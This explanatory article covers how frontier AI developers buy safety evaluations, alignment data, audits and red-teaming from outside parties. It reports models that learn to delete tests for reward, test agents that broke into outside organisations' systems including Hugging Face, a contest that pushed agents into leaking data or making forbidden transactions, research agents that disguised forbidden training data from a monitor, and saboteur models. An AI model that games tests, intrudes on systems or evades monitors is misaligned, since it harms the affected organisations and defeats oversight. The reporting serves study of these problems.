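# Paying outside parties for AI safety evaluations and alignment data

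## What AI companies buy from outsiders, and who sells it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders do some of these companies' safety work. They supply data for training models to behave as intended, write tests that measure what the models do, and in a few cases check whether a developer's claims about safety are true. Developers pay for some of this work. For the rest, they provide only access to models, documents and staff, and a nonprofit or a government bears most of the cost.

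Few people outside the industry took an interest in these arrangements until the summer of 2026. It emerged then that AI systems being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had got into the computers of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them, and people began to ask who these evaluators were and who paid them.

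### Data, tests and audits

The simplest piece of alignment data is a preference comparison. For example, a model gives two answers to a question about getting rid of a wasps' nest, one suggesting petrol and a match and the other a pest controller, and a rater marks the better answer. The question, both answers and the rater's choice make up one item of data. Developers collect these comparisons in bulk. Meta reported more than a million for its 2023 Llama 2 models.

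Developers use the comparisons to change a model's behaviour in two steps. First they train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It assigns a number, r, to each answer to a question, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers. The usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. In the second step the original model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because training otherwise tends to produce strange text that scores well but that no rater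 would like. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and fit the original model to the comparisons directly.) No human sees most of the answers that the reward model scores, so a bad habit among the raters, such as favouring long or flattering answers, can spread well beyond the questions they judged.

Developers also buy practice tasks with automatic scoring, called reinforcement learning (RL) environments. One might contain a copy of a software project with a bug in it and a program that awards a point when the repaired code passes its tests. Training then works much as before, with the scoring program in place of the reward model. The supplier's judgement of what counts as success is now written into that program, so if a model can earn the point by deleting the tests, training will teach it to do so.

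A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Scale AI, which also sells training data, created Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to Scale's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The exam measures ability with about 2,500 expert-level questions that have short, checkable answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Other benchmarks measure conduct, such as AILuminate, a set of prompts from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons that invite harmful replies. Either kind of test loses its value if the developer has trained on the questions, and MLCommons keeps reserve prompts so it can rotate them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google DeepMind staff, writing about the same work, stressed that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts.

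An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using evidence that need not be public. Anthropic publishes risk reports that describe the dangers its models might pose and why it thinks those dangers are under control. In October 2026 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Such a review may involve no new tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the job as tracing the argument from test results to safety conclusion and looking for weak steps, such as the developer treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is no danger.

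Alignment data, benchmarks and audits differ in who uses them. A developer that buys poor alignment data gets a worse model, so it has its own reasons to care about quality. It can use a benchmark privately or advertise the score. An audit is largely meant to persuade other people, so the developer arranges, and sometimes pays for, a product that customers, governments and the public will rely on. Most of the dispute over payment concerns audits.

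### Third parties, and what they examine

First-party work is done by the developer's own staff. Second-party work is done by someone with a business interest in the outcome, typically a customer checking a product before buying it. Third-party work is done by someone who is neither developer nor customer and has no stake in the result. Real arrangements often don't fit these categories well.

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, which PYMNTS summarises in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. A competitor has a stake in the results, but in this case Anthropic judged two of OpenAI's models to be at least as well aligned as its own. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, also runs a joint business group with Anthropic.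 Accenture therefore looks more like a second party doing a third party's job.

Other outsiders work for the safety team instead of checking it. The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessment into three functions. An assessor can confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing their design, probe the model with different methods of its own, or supplement the in-house team with skills and staff it lacks. The forum counts all three as third-party assessment, but the last is close to ordinary contracting. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will embed researchers at OpenAI, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for what they find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing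 contract work". That seems right, and contract work is fine as long as nobody presents it as an independent check.

Testing a model also differs from auditing a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. They define an audit as covering the whole company and requiring evaluation, verification and deep access to non-public information. They argue for this wider scope because a model can pass every test while its developer protects the model's files poorly or uses a more dangerous system internally that customers never touch. They found that outside assessments at the end of 2025 dealt mainly with models and seldom with governance or safety culture.

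Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much an outsider can conclude from them. At the lowest level, the auditor relies on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which the researchers say is not yet feasible. When they wrote, auditing in the full sense they define did not exist. However, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and they counted that review among the first audits at the lowest level.

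Outsiders can judge a company without auditing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on their safety practices and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such an index does not need a developer's permission, but it cannot verify what a company says about its internal affairs.

### Ways of buying

Developers obtain these goods in roughly six ways.

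- **Contract with a vendor.** The developer specifies the work, and the vendor recruits people, manages them and delivers the results. Data vendors work like this, and so does Accenture, whose evaluation work Anthropic funds directly.
- **Open task platform.** The developer posts the tasks itself and screens whoever applies. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 raters, some through Scale AI and some through the freelance marketplace Upwork, so one project can use both routes.
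- **Purchase of RL environments.** Here the developer buys software and not labour. It can run the same environment any number of times, and unless the contract is exclusive the seller can offer it to a rival.
- **Bounty or competition.** The buyer pays only for results. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, for a technique that would defeat its safeguards across many subjects at once. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam gathered questions with a prize pool of $500,000.
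- **Grant.** The developer says what it would like someone to measure and invites proposals. Anthropic opened a programme of this kind in 2024. Tarantola, in *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*, reported that it wanted tests of cyber, biological and other risks, was willing to fund tens of thousands of new questions and tasks, and complained that demand for good evaluations was outrunning supply.
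- **Unpaid access.** No fee changes hands. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that nonprofit sets out terms for six weeks of work from early December 2026: it takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks.

Even in the last case, the evaluator benefits from access to an unreleased model, which it cannot study without the developer's consent. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs access to their models and uses their products for free, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

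### The suppliers

Companies dominate the sale of data. Among evaluators the picture is mixed, and many of the best-known names are nonprofits.

| Supplier | What it supplies | Kind of body |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Turing | Ratings, expert-written examples and other training data | Companies |
| Prolific, Upwork | Access to raters and freelancers | Companies |
| Mechanize, Prime Intellect | RL environments | Companies |
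| Vals AI | Benchmarks for particular industries | Company |
| MLCommons | The AILuminate benchmark | Nonprofit consortium |
| Center for AI Safety | Benchmarks, some built with Scale AI | Nonprofit |
| METR | Tests of autonomous ability, reviews of risk reports, incident investigations | Nonprofit |
| Apollo Research | Tests for covert misbehaviour by models | Began as a nonprofit |
| Transluce | Reviews of developers' alignment tests | Nonprofit |
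| SecureBio | Biological-risk tests and reviews | Nonprofit |
| Redwood Research | Research on loss of control, incident investigations | Nonprofit |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings | Company |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Embedded evaluation, safeguard testing | Company |
| UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests before release | State bodies |

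The evaluators are small compared with the developers they examine. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff and Vals AI roughly 30, up from eight at the start of the year. The state bodies have public funding, which the others lack, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the evaluating.

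### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and disclosed that the evaluation team that later became METR had tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. Britain and the United States announced state testing institutes that November. According to Miles Brundage and colleagues, the institutes' staff found problems in later models that led developers to make fixes before release. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched AVERI, an institute for frontier AI auditing, in January 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models, and METR and Redwood staff helped to investigate. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's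 Sam Altman promised to match him. At the end of that month, the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as working inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training and question the people responsible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR had begun such work at the company by 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot with narrower access.

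### The views in dispute

Some people want developers to buy more from outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessment validates the company's safety claims and protects against blind spots. Others think the work belongs inside the company, with the people who know the systems best and cannot carry secrets to a rival. Developers' fear of such leaks recurs throughout the negotiations that Reuters describes in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A third group distrusts any assurance a developer arranges for itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams and choose which of its staff they meet. A fourth group accepts outside evaluators but wants someone other than the developer to choose and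 pay them. In Fathom's version, governments would license the evaluators. A company can hold more than one of these views. Anthropic funds Accenture's work itself, but CNBC quotes it as saying that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

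## The case for paying outside suppliers

People who want developers to buy more from outsiders argue that outside audits matter because a developer's claims about its own safety give little assurance to anyone who cannot check them. They also argue that a specialist can produce alignment data better or more cheaply than each developer could alone.

### Credibility, expertise and comparison

Suppose a developer states that its new model gives no useful help with making a biological weapon. An outside reader cannot test this. The relevant experiments may use versions of the model that the public never gets, and the developer has good reason to withhold details that might help someone build one. Brundage and colleagues argue that more openness would not solve the problem, because much of the evidence should stay confidential and takes an expert to interpret. They think outsiders are right to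 be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

The case for outside evaluation rests partly on incentives. A developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release while competing to release it, and its safety team can come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off early. Members of a close-knit team also tend to share assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves. An outsider with the same evidence and no launch date to meet should be less prone to both problems. A developer that expects an outside review may also put better safeguards in place beforehand.

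Careful developers could gain commercially as well. Safety work costs money, and a careless developer can publish the same reassurances without doing any. If customers cannot tell the two companies apart, the careless one has lower costs and an equally good reputation, a problem economists call adverse selection. An audit would let the careful company show the difference. It would also let a hospital or a ministry rely on a shared assessment instead of investigating the model itself. The example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, shows that companies will pay for a certificate if people avoid products without one. The commercial argument would fail if customers bought unaudited models just as readily, because an audit would then only add cost. Brundage and colleagues accept that patchy participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage.

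A more practical argument is that outside suppliers have expertise that AI companies lack. Few AI companies employ many virologists, but they need to know what someone trying to make a bioweapon could learn from their models. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one, and asked them to devise biological scenarios and work through them. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The scores for novices are opinions, which are weaker evidence than watching novices try, but a developer without biologists could not have produced them.

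Sometimes a developer has equipment that outside evaluators lack, but they can still review its work. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate the worst that a criminal might do with them. Few organisations outside the large developers are equipped for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results instead of repeating the work. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

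An evaluator that works with several developers can also make comparisons that none of them could make alone. It can notice that two companies have the same weakness, or tell one company about a safeguard that works at another. Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing, with governments setting standards and punishing negligent auditors. They doubt that governments can keep up technically, and they worry about concentrating too much power over AI in one institution.

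Some of the people making these arguments stand to benefit. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, which carry out or promote outside assessment. But most of the reasoning doesn't depend on their authority. It supports outside checking, and every step would still hold if a charity or a government paid for it.

### The economics of bought data

Payment is harder to avoid with data, and specialist suppliers can spread fixed costs across buyers. Suppose an RL environment costs $200,000 to build and another $20,000 to adapt for each buyer. A developer that builds it alone spends $220,000. If ten developers buy it from the same supplier, the cost comes to $40,000 each. Preference comparisons are harder to share, because each developer's raters judge its own model's answers by its own rules, but a supplier can still spread the cost of finding,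 vetting and managing raters. According to Kim's *Mercor* (2026), a study of that data vendor written for investors, developers need thousands of domain experts to judge answers, attack models and build environments, and ordinary recruitment firms take months to find them.

In the summer of 2022, two recent graduates tried to build a company on this argument. It would sell alignment researchers custom data from unusually skilled people. Before building anything, they interviewed about 15 researchers, most of whom used human data in their work, and asked concrete questions to avoid getting merely polite encouragement.

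The researchers interviewed had trouble with data. Someone at OpenAI estimated that collecting it took about 60% of the effort on WebGPT, which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web. A small fraction of the workers often supplied most of the data, and the most competent were hard to get for steady hours. A researcher on another team had recently spent a month screening raters, rewriting instructions and preparing quality checks. That team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better feedback. Across the interviews, people asked for skilled workers, quick revisions and a supplier who understood the research.

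But nobody described the lack of a supplier as an urgent obstacle. OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research had both used the data vendor Surge AI and were fairly happy with it. Redwood thought most of the remaining difficulty came from the work itself, because people are slower and messier than code. One OpenAI researcher said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than carrying it out. The larger developers were also building their own data teams.

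The pair considered starting by competing for a prize instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, was offering up to $1.2 million for a set of 100 interactive stories, each about 300,000 words long and annotated with the narrator's thoughts. They decided against it because payment depended on one person's judgement and they doubted that the institute had a clear use for the stories. They eventually dropped the whole plan. Even if things went unusually well, they expected to have about ten staff after five years.

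The pair gave up largely because an outside supplier was already doing the job well enough, so this episode is not evidence against outside suppliers. They failed to find a gap for a company serving only alignment researchers. Their sample was small and informal, but these were the people most likely to want the service.

The data industry has since grown much larger. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor, then three years old, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Gross revenue usually includes what such a company pays its contractors. Surge has more than a million raters and experts and has never taken outside investment, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*. In 2022 Surge reportedly had no real pool of people with medical expertise to offer, which mattered for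 experiments on supervising models in specialist fields, but vendors now compete on such expertise.

The two graduates had predicted that human feedback would become big business, and it did. But most of the money comes from companies that also need the data to improve their products, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the spending is for alignment. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosure of what it instructs its main sources of human-made data to produce. The line between alignment and product spending may be unclear even inside the companies, because data bought for safety can also make a model more capable.

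The growth therefore strengthens the case for buying data from outsiders but gives little support to the idea of an alignment-only vendor. RL environments are the most likely exception. A seller can build an environment, such as one that tests whether a model cheats when its task is impossible, and offer it to every developer, which was much harder with custom ratings. A newcomer would still face large competitors. In July 2026, Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune. Futurum Group's *Mercor's Acquisition of Deeptune* describes the deal as combining a network of five million experts with a platform for building simulations.

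### Revenue instead of donations

Some advocates of for-profit safety companies make the broader claim that sales should fund safety work wherever possible. Their main argument is that sales show whether the work is useful. A company with a useless product runs out of customers and visibly fails, whereas a nonprofit can continue for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers that its work matters, even if nobody uses it. Selling safety tools also spreads them to buyers with no view about AI risk, such as bank managers who want to stop their AI systems from leaking customer records. And governments find it easier to require a safeguard once companies can buy one.

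The other argument is that outside suppliers can raise money from investors, who have more of it to give than philanthropists do. Advocates put venture investment in AI at around $190 billion in 2025 and point out that one young company raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. Philanthropic money also comes from fewer people, so a project can end because one funder changes their mind.

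Critics reply that safety companies have a poor record of keeping to their original purpose. The usual example is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now competes at the frontier. Defenders answer that its position gave it the influence to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that a few cases don't establish a pattern. A more radical objection is that unreliable AI is hard to deploy, so a company that makes it reliable helps developers go faster. Defenders think commercial and national rivalry would drive the race anyway.

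The funding argument looks weaker than it did, because donors can evidently pay for more than a few small teams. METR, a nonprofit, reported about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is more than the $40 million investment round that Gray Swan, which sells AI security tools, announced in its *Latest News*. However, one nonprofit's success does not prove that donors would support thirty.

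Revenue doesn't guarantee independence either. Makers of foundation models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, so the company relies on a few very large customers rather than on donors. Revenue is also a better guide to quality for training data, which the buyer uses itself, than for audits.

### A red-teaming competition

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. In the spring of 2025 Gray Swan, started by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, ran a month-long public red-teaming contest with the UK AI Security Institute. Entrants attacked 22 AI agents, many with simulated tools for taking actions. They tried to make the agents misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as revealing confidential information or making a forbidden transaction. They had to work by hand and did not know whose model they were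 attacking.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how the organisers divided the $171,800 in prizes:

| Prize money | What it rewarded |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | Breaking the most combinations of model and behaviour |
| $45,000 | Each successful attack, in equal shares, up to a limit |
| $25,800 | Being first to make a given model fail in every way on that round's list |
| $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models refused |
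| $5,000 | A newcomer's first success |

Entrants earned no extra leaderboard points for repeating a success against the same model, which encouraged them to search widely. The prizes for refusals addressed the opposite fault, excessive refusal, because a model that refuses everything is very safe but useless. An AI panel judged attempts immediately, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to human experts. The British institute, the contest's main sponsor, handled the appeals.

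Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes (about 3.4%). Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that nearly 2,000 people entered the competition and 161 won money. The prize money came to about $2.80 per successful attack. That figure excludes the cost of computing, staff and judging, and is low partly because more than nine in ten entrants won nothing. Five people tied for first place with 924 distinct successes each. Since 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably beaten 21 of the models in all 44 listed ways and had no targets left.

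Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other developers that co-sponsored the contest received the full set of attacks, which they could use to build tests and measure the safeguards of later models. The public got a ranking of the models, in which attacks succeeded 1.47% of the time against the most resistant, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6.49% of the time against the least resistant, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Small differences in the ranking mean little, because entrants chose where to focus their effort and two models joined late, but these factors are less likely to explain a fourfold difference. Gray Swan kept seven models anonymous at their developers' request, so the public can't use the ranking to assess those models.

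*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented the results at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In a smaller contest that followed, more than 400 entrants attacked 13 models, and every model failed at least once. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, reports that attacks which beat the more resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, while the reverse was less common. More capable models were not consistently safer. These findings are good evidence for the argument from comparison, because no developer could have learned them by testing only its own models.

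The buyers have also come back. Gray Swan gave away $40,000 at its first contest in autumn 2024, and in October 2026 it announced a $300,000 challenge with several leading developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of a related contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection was also helping to pay for a new three-week bounty, partly to improve future models and safeguards. Their return suggests that developers find the attacks useful, although the sums are small for them and sponsorship is good publicity. Gray Swan has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such attacks, but it promised entrants in the 2025 contest that it would not train its defences on their work.

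### What requires payment, and what requires only access

Credible checking requires access that only the developer can grant, but not the developer's money, as METR's unpaid reviews show. METR relies on donations, apart from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It accepts free model use, which is worth a great deal, but a developer could provide that to any evaluator without paying a fee.

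To compare models from several developers, an evaluator needs access to them on similar terms, and payment from any one developer doesn't help with that. If the models are already sold to the public, the evaluator may not need special permission. A contest needs prizes, computing and judges, but a government can fund these, as the main sponsor of a 2025 contest did. Developers also contributed to that contest, which made it larger and got them the data.

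Somebody has to pay for experts' time, and the developer is often the obvious candidate. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and says that this compensation never depends on what they find. Some assessors decline it. A biologist on a charity's payroll can manage without the fee, but a self-employed one who gives up several weeks probably can't. A developer that pays a fee can also agree a delivery date. Evaluators funded by grants choose their own projects, and even METR is too small to review every new model from every developer. Donors' money is also limited, and whatever they spend on checking a very rich company's products can't go to safety work that no company would pay for.

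Custom training data almost always requires a contract. The developer needs thousands of hours of work done to its own specification, usually in confidence, and only the developer will use the result. A donor might pay for a public dataset for researchers, but has little reason to pay for private ratings used in one company's product.

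## The case for doing the work in-house, and the case against trusting bought assurance

People oppose buying safety work from outsiders for different reasons. Some expect the developer's own staff to do the work better and more discreetly. Others trust the developer no more than they trust anyone it hires. They fear that a paid review will reassure people who should stay worried, and a bigger internal safety team would not satisfy them.

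### Knowledge and secrets

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes a moderate case for in-house work. It says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, mainly because internal teams know the system and how the company built it. It also suggests that employees could do some of the open-ended testing that usually goes to outsiders, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. The forum's members are developers, so they have an interest in keeping control of the process.

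Inside knowledge matters because a model can fail a test of a dangerous ability simply because the tester phrased the task badly, supplied the wrong tools or used an old version. The people who trained the model are more likely to notice such problems, and they can repeat the test whenever the model changes. When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, it could not train the model further on particular tasks and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI's own staff could do that training and had the final version, and the company acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both.

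Qualified outsiders are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few people combine deep subject knowledge with skill at drawing out what a model can do. But developers don't have many safety staff either. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the research firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. xAI did not respond, and the other three companies called the estimates too low but didn't offer their own figures. A count like this will miss people, but it would have to be far too low for internal capacity to look plentiful.

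The confidentiality argument is that each outsider with access adds to the risk of a leak. Someone who steals a model's files can run it without the developer's safeguards. Training methods leak even more easily, because a rival can save months of work just by hearing that an approach succeeded. An evaluator who works for several developers may accidentally reveal this. A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue after a leak, but the rival still keeps what it learned.

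Data vendors have given developers reason to worry. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which was also working for Meta's competitors. Reuters reported within days that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. That month Business Insider also found that Scale had kept confidential project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in files that anyone with the link could open.

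Developers usually respond by restricting what outsiders see. The forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. But the developer normally decides what the minimum is, and an evaluator looking for unknown problems can't say in advance which documents will reveal them. Secrecy rules can also discourage staff from talking. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators will learn less from staff, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

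A developer can show confidential material to an outside evaluator without publishing it. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and assessed the redactions against four criteria. This gave readers who couldn't see the missing passages an outside opinion on the decision to remove them. The evaluator could still leak the material, so this arrangement suits a few well-vetted evaluators better than an open market.

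### The "fabricated option"

In 2024 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the rules it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the policy for leaving the main decisions to the chief executive and one other officer, and suggested "strong third-party auditing" as a more ambitious alternative. An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no third party that could do such an audit, and that the suggestion felt to him like a "fabricated option", one that people recommend but nobody can choose. His colleague Sam Bowman thought the lack of competent, widely respected bodies to judge such questions was the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't solve directly.

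METR acknowledged that it did not have enough staff to promise every large developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. But it considered developers' unwillingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck. It also listed useful jobs that would take little of its time, such as commenting on a safety policy, going through a checklist of good practice or placing one employee inside a developer to observe. It was willing to let developers publicly blame it for any evaluation it lacked the staff to run.

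By October 2026, six METR researchers had employee-level access at Anthropic, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR had described a small version of this two years earlier, and it became possible when a developer agreed. METR used the access to investigate how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions.

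Staffing remained a serious problem. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire researchers even though it had raised plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and said six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with the lab's internal documents.

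The Anthropic employee was right that evaluators had too few people, and they still do, but "fabricated" was too strong. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access while METR was still short of staff, and the work was useful anyway. Waiting for the profession to mature before granting access would also be self-defeating, because people learn to evaluate frontier developers largely by doing it.

### Automated researchers

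A newer argument for working in-house is that developers will soon need to buy less human work, because their own models can do it. In 2022 Anthropic researchers trained a model to be harmless by having it criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. A model, instead of human raters, then judged which answers were less harmful. By 2026 researchers were automating the choice of training method as well as the production of data. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that, with very little human help, reduces failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

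The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026. A later version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The researchers assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small models that anyone can download. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and wrote it up, then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the score before trying again. The rules forbade them to use benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

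For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

They combined the benchmark scores for each failure with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

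The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. For comparison, 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would have cost about $960, against $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though the agents' figure excludes the chips used for training.

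Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could improve theirs over roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. The researchers say the results support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference look larger than it was by comparing the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for humans, which is an average over all the human proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one, so the best human method must have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

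Another of their experiments matters more to companies that sell data. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training, and let Sonnet create training examples. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had found a set of some 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It built the set from templates and public datasets, so nobody had to buy a million human comparisons. However, the score covered only the ten failures Sonnet was trying to fix, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

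These methods depend on good tests. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and they would have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. Developers that adopt the approach may buy less training data and more benchmarks. They will also need to monitor the agents. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in some they tried to disguise forbidden training data. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have had the same blind spots.

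Much alignment research has no benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that it includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated research could therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and the developer would go on to its next model wrongly confident that it was safe. But human reviewers sometimes catch problems that automated ones miss. In one Anthropic experiment with three saboteur models, an automated auditor working alone found one, and a person reading the most suspicious transcripts caught the other two.

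### Credit and blame

Sceptics of bought assurance worry that a developer can gain credit it has not earned even if everybody involved is honest. Suppose a respected evaluator spends three weeks testing a model for one danger and reports the results accurately. The developer names the evaluator in its launch announcement, and many readers will remember the name but forget how narrow the test was. A wider investigation would cost more and might find problems, so a developer interested mainly in its reputation has reason to buy the narrow one.

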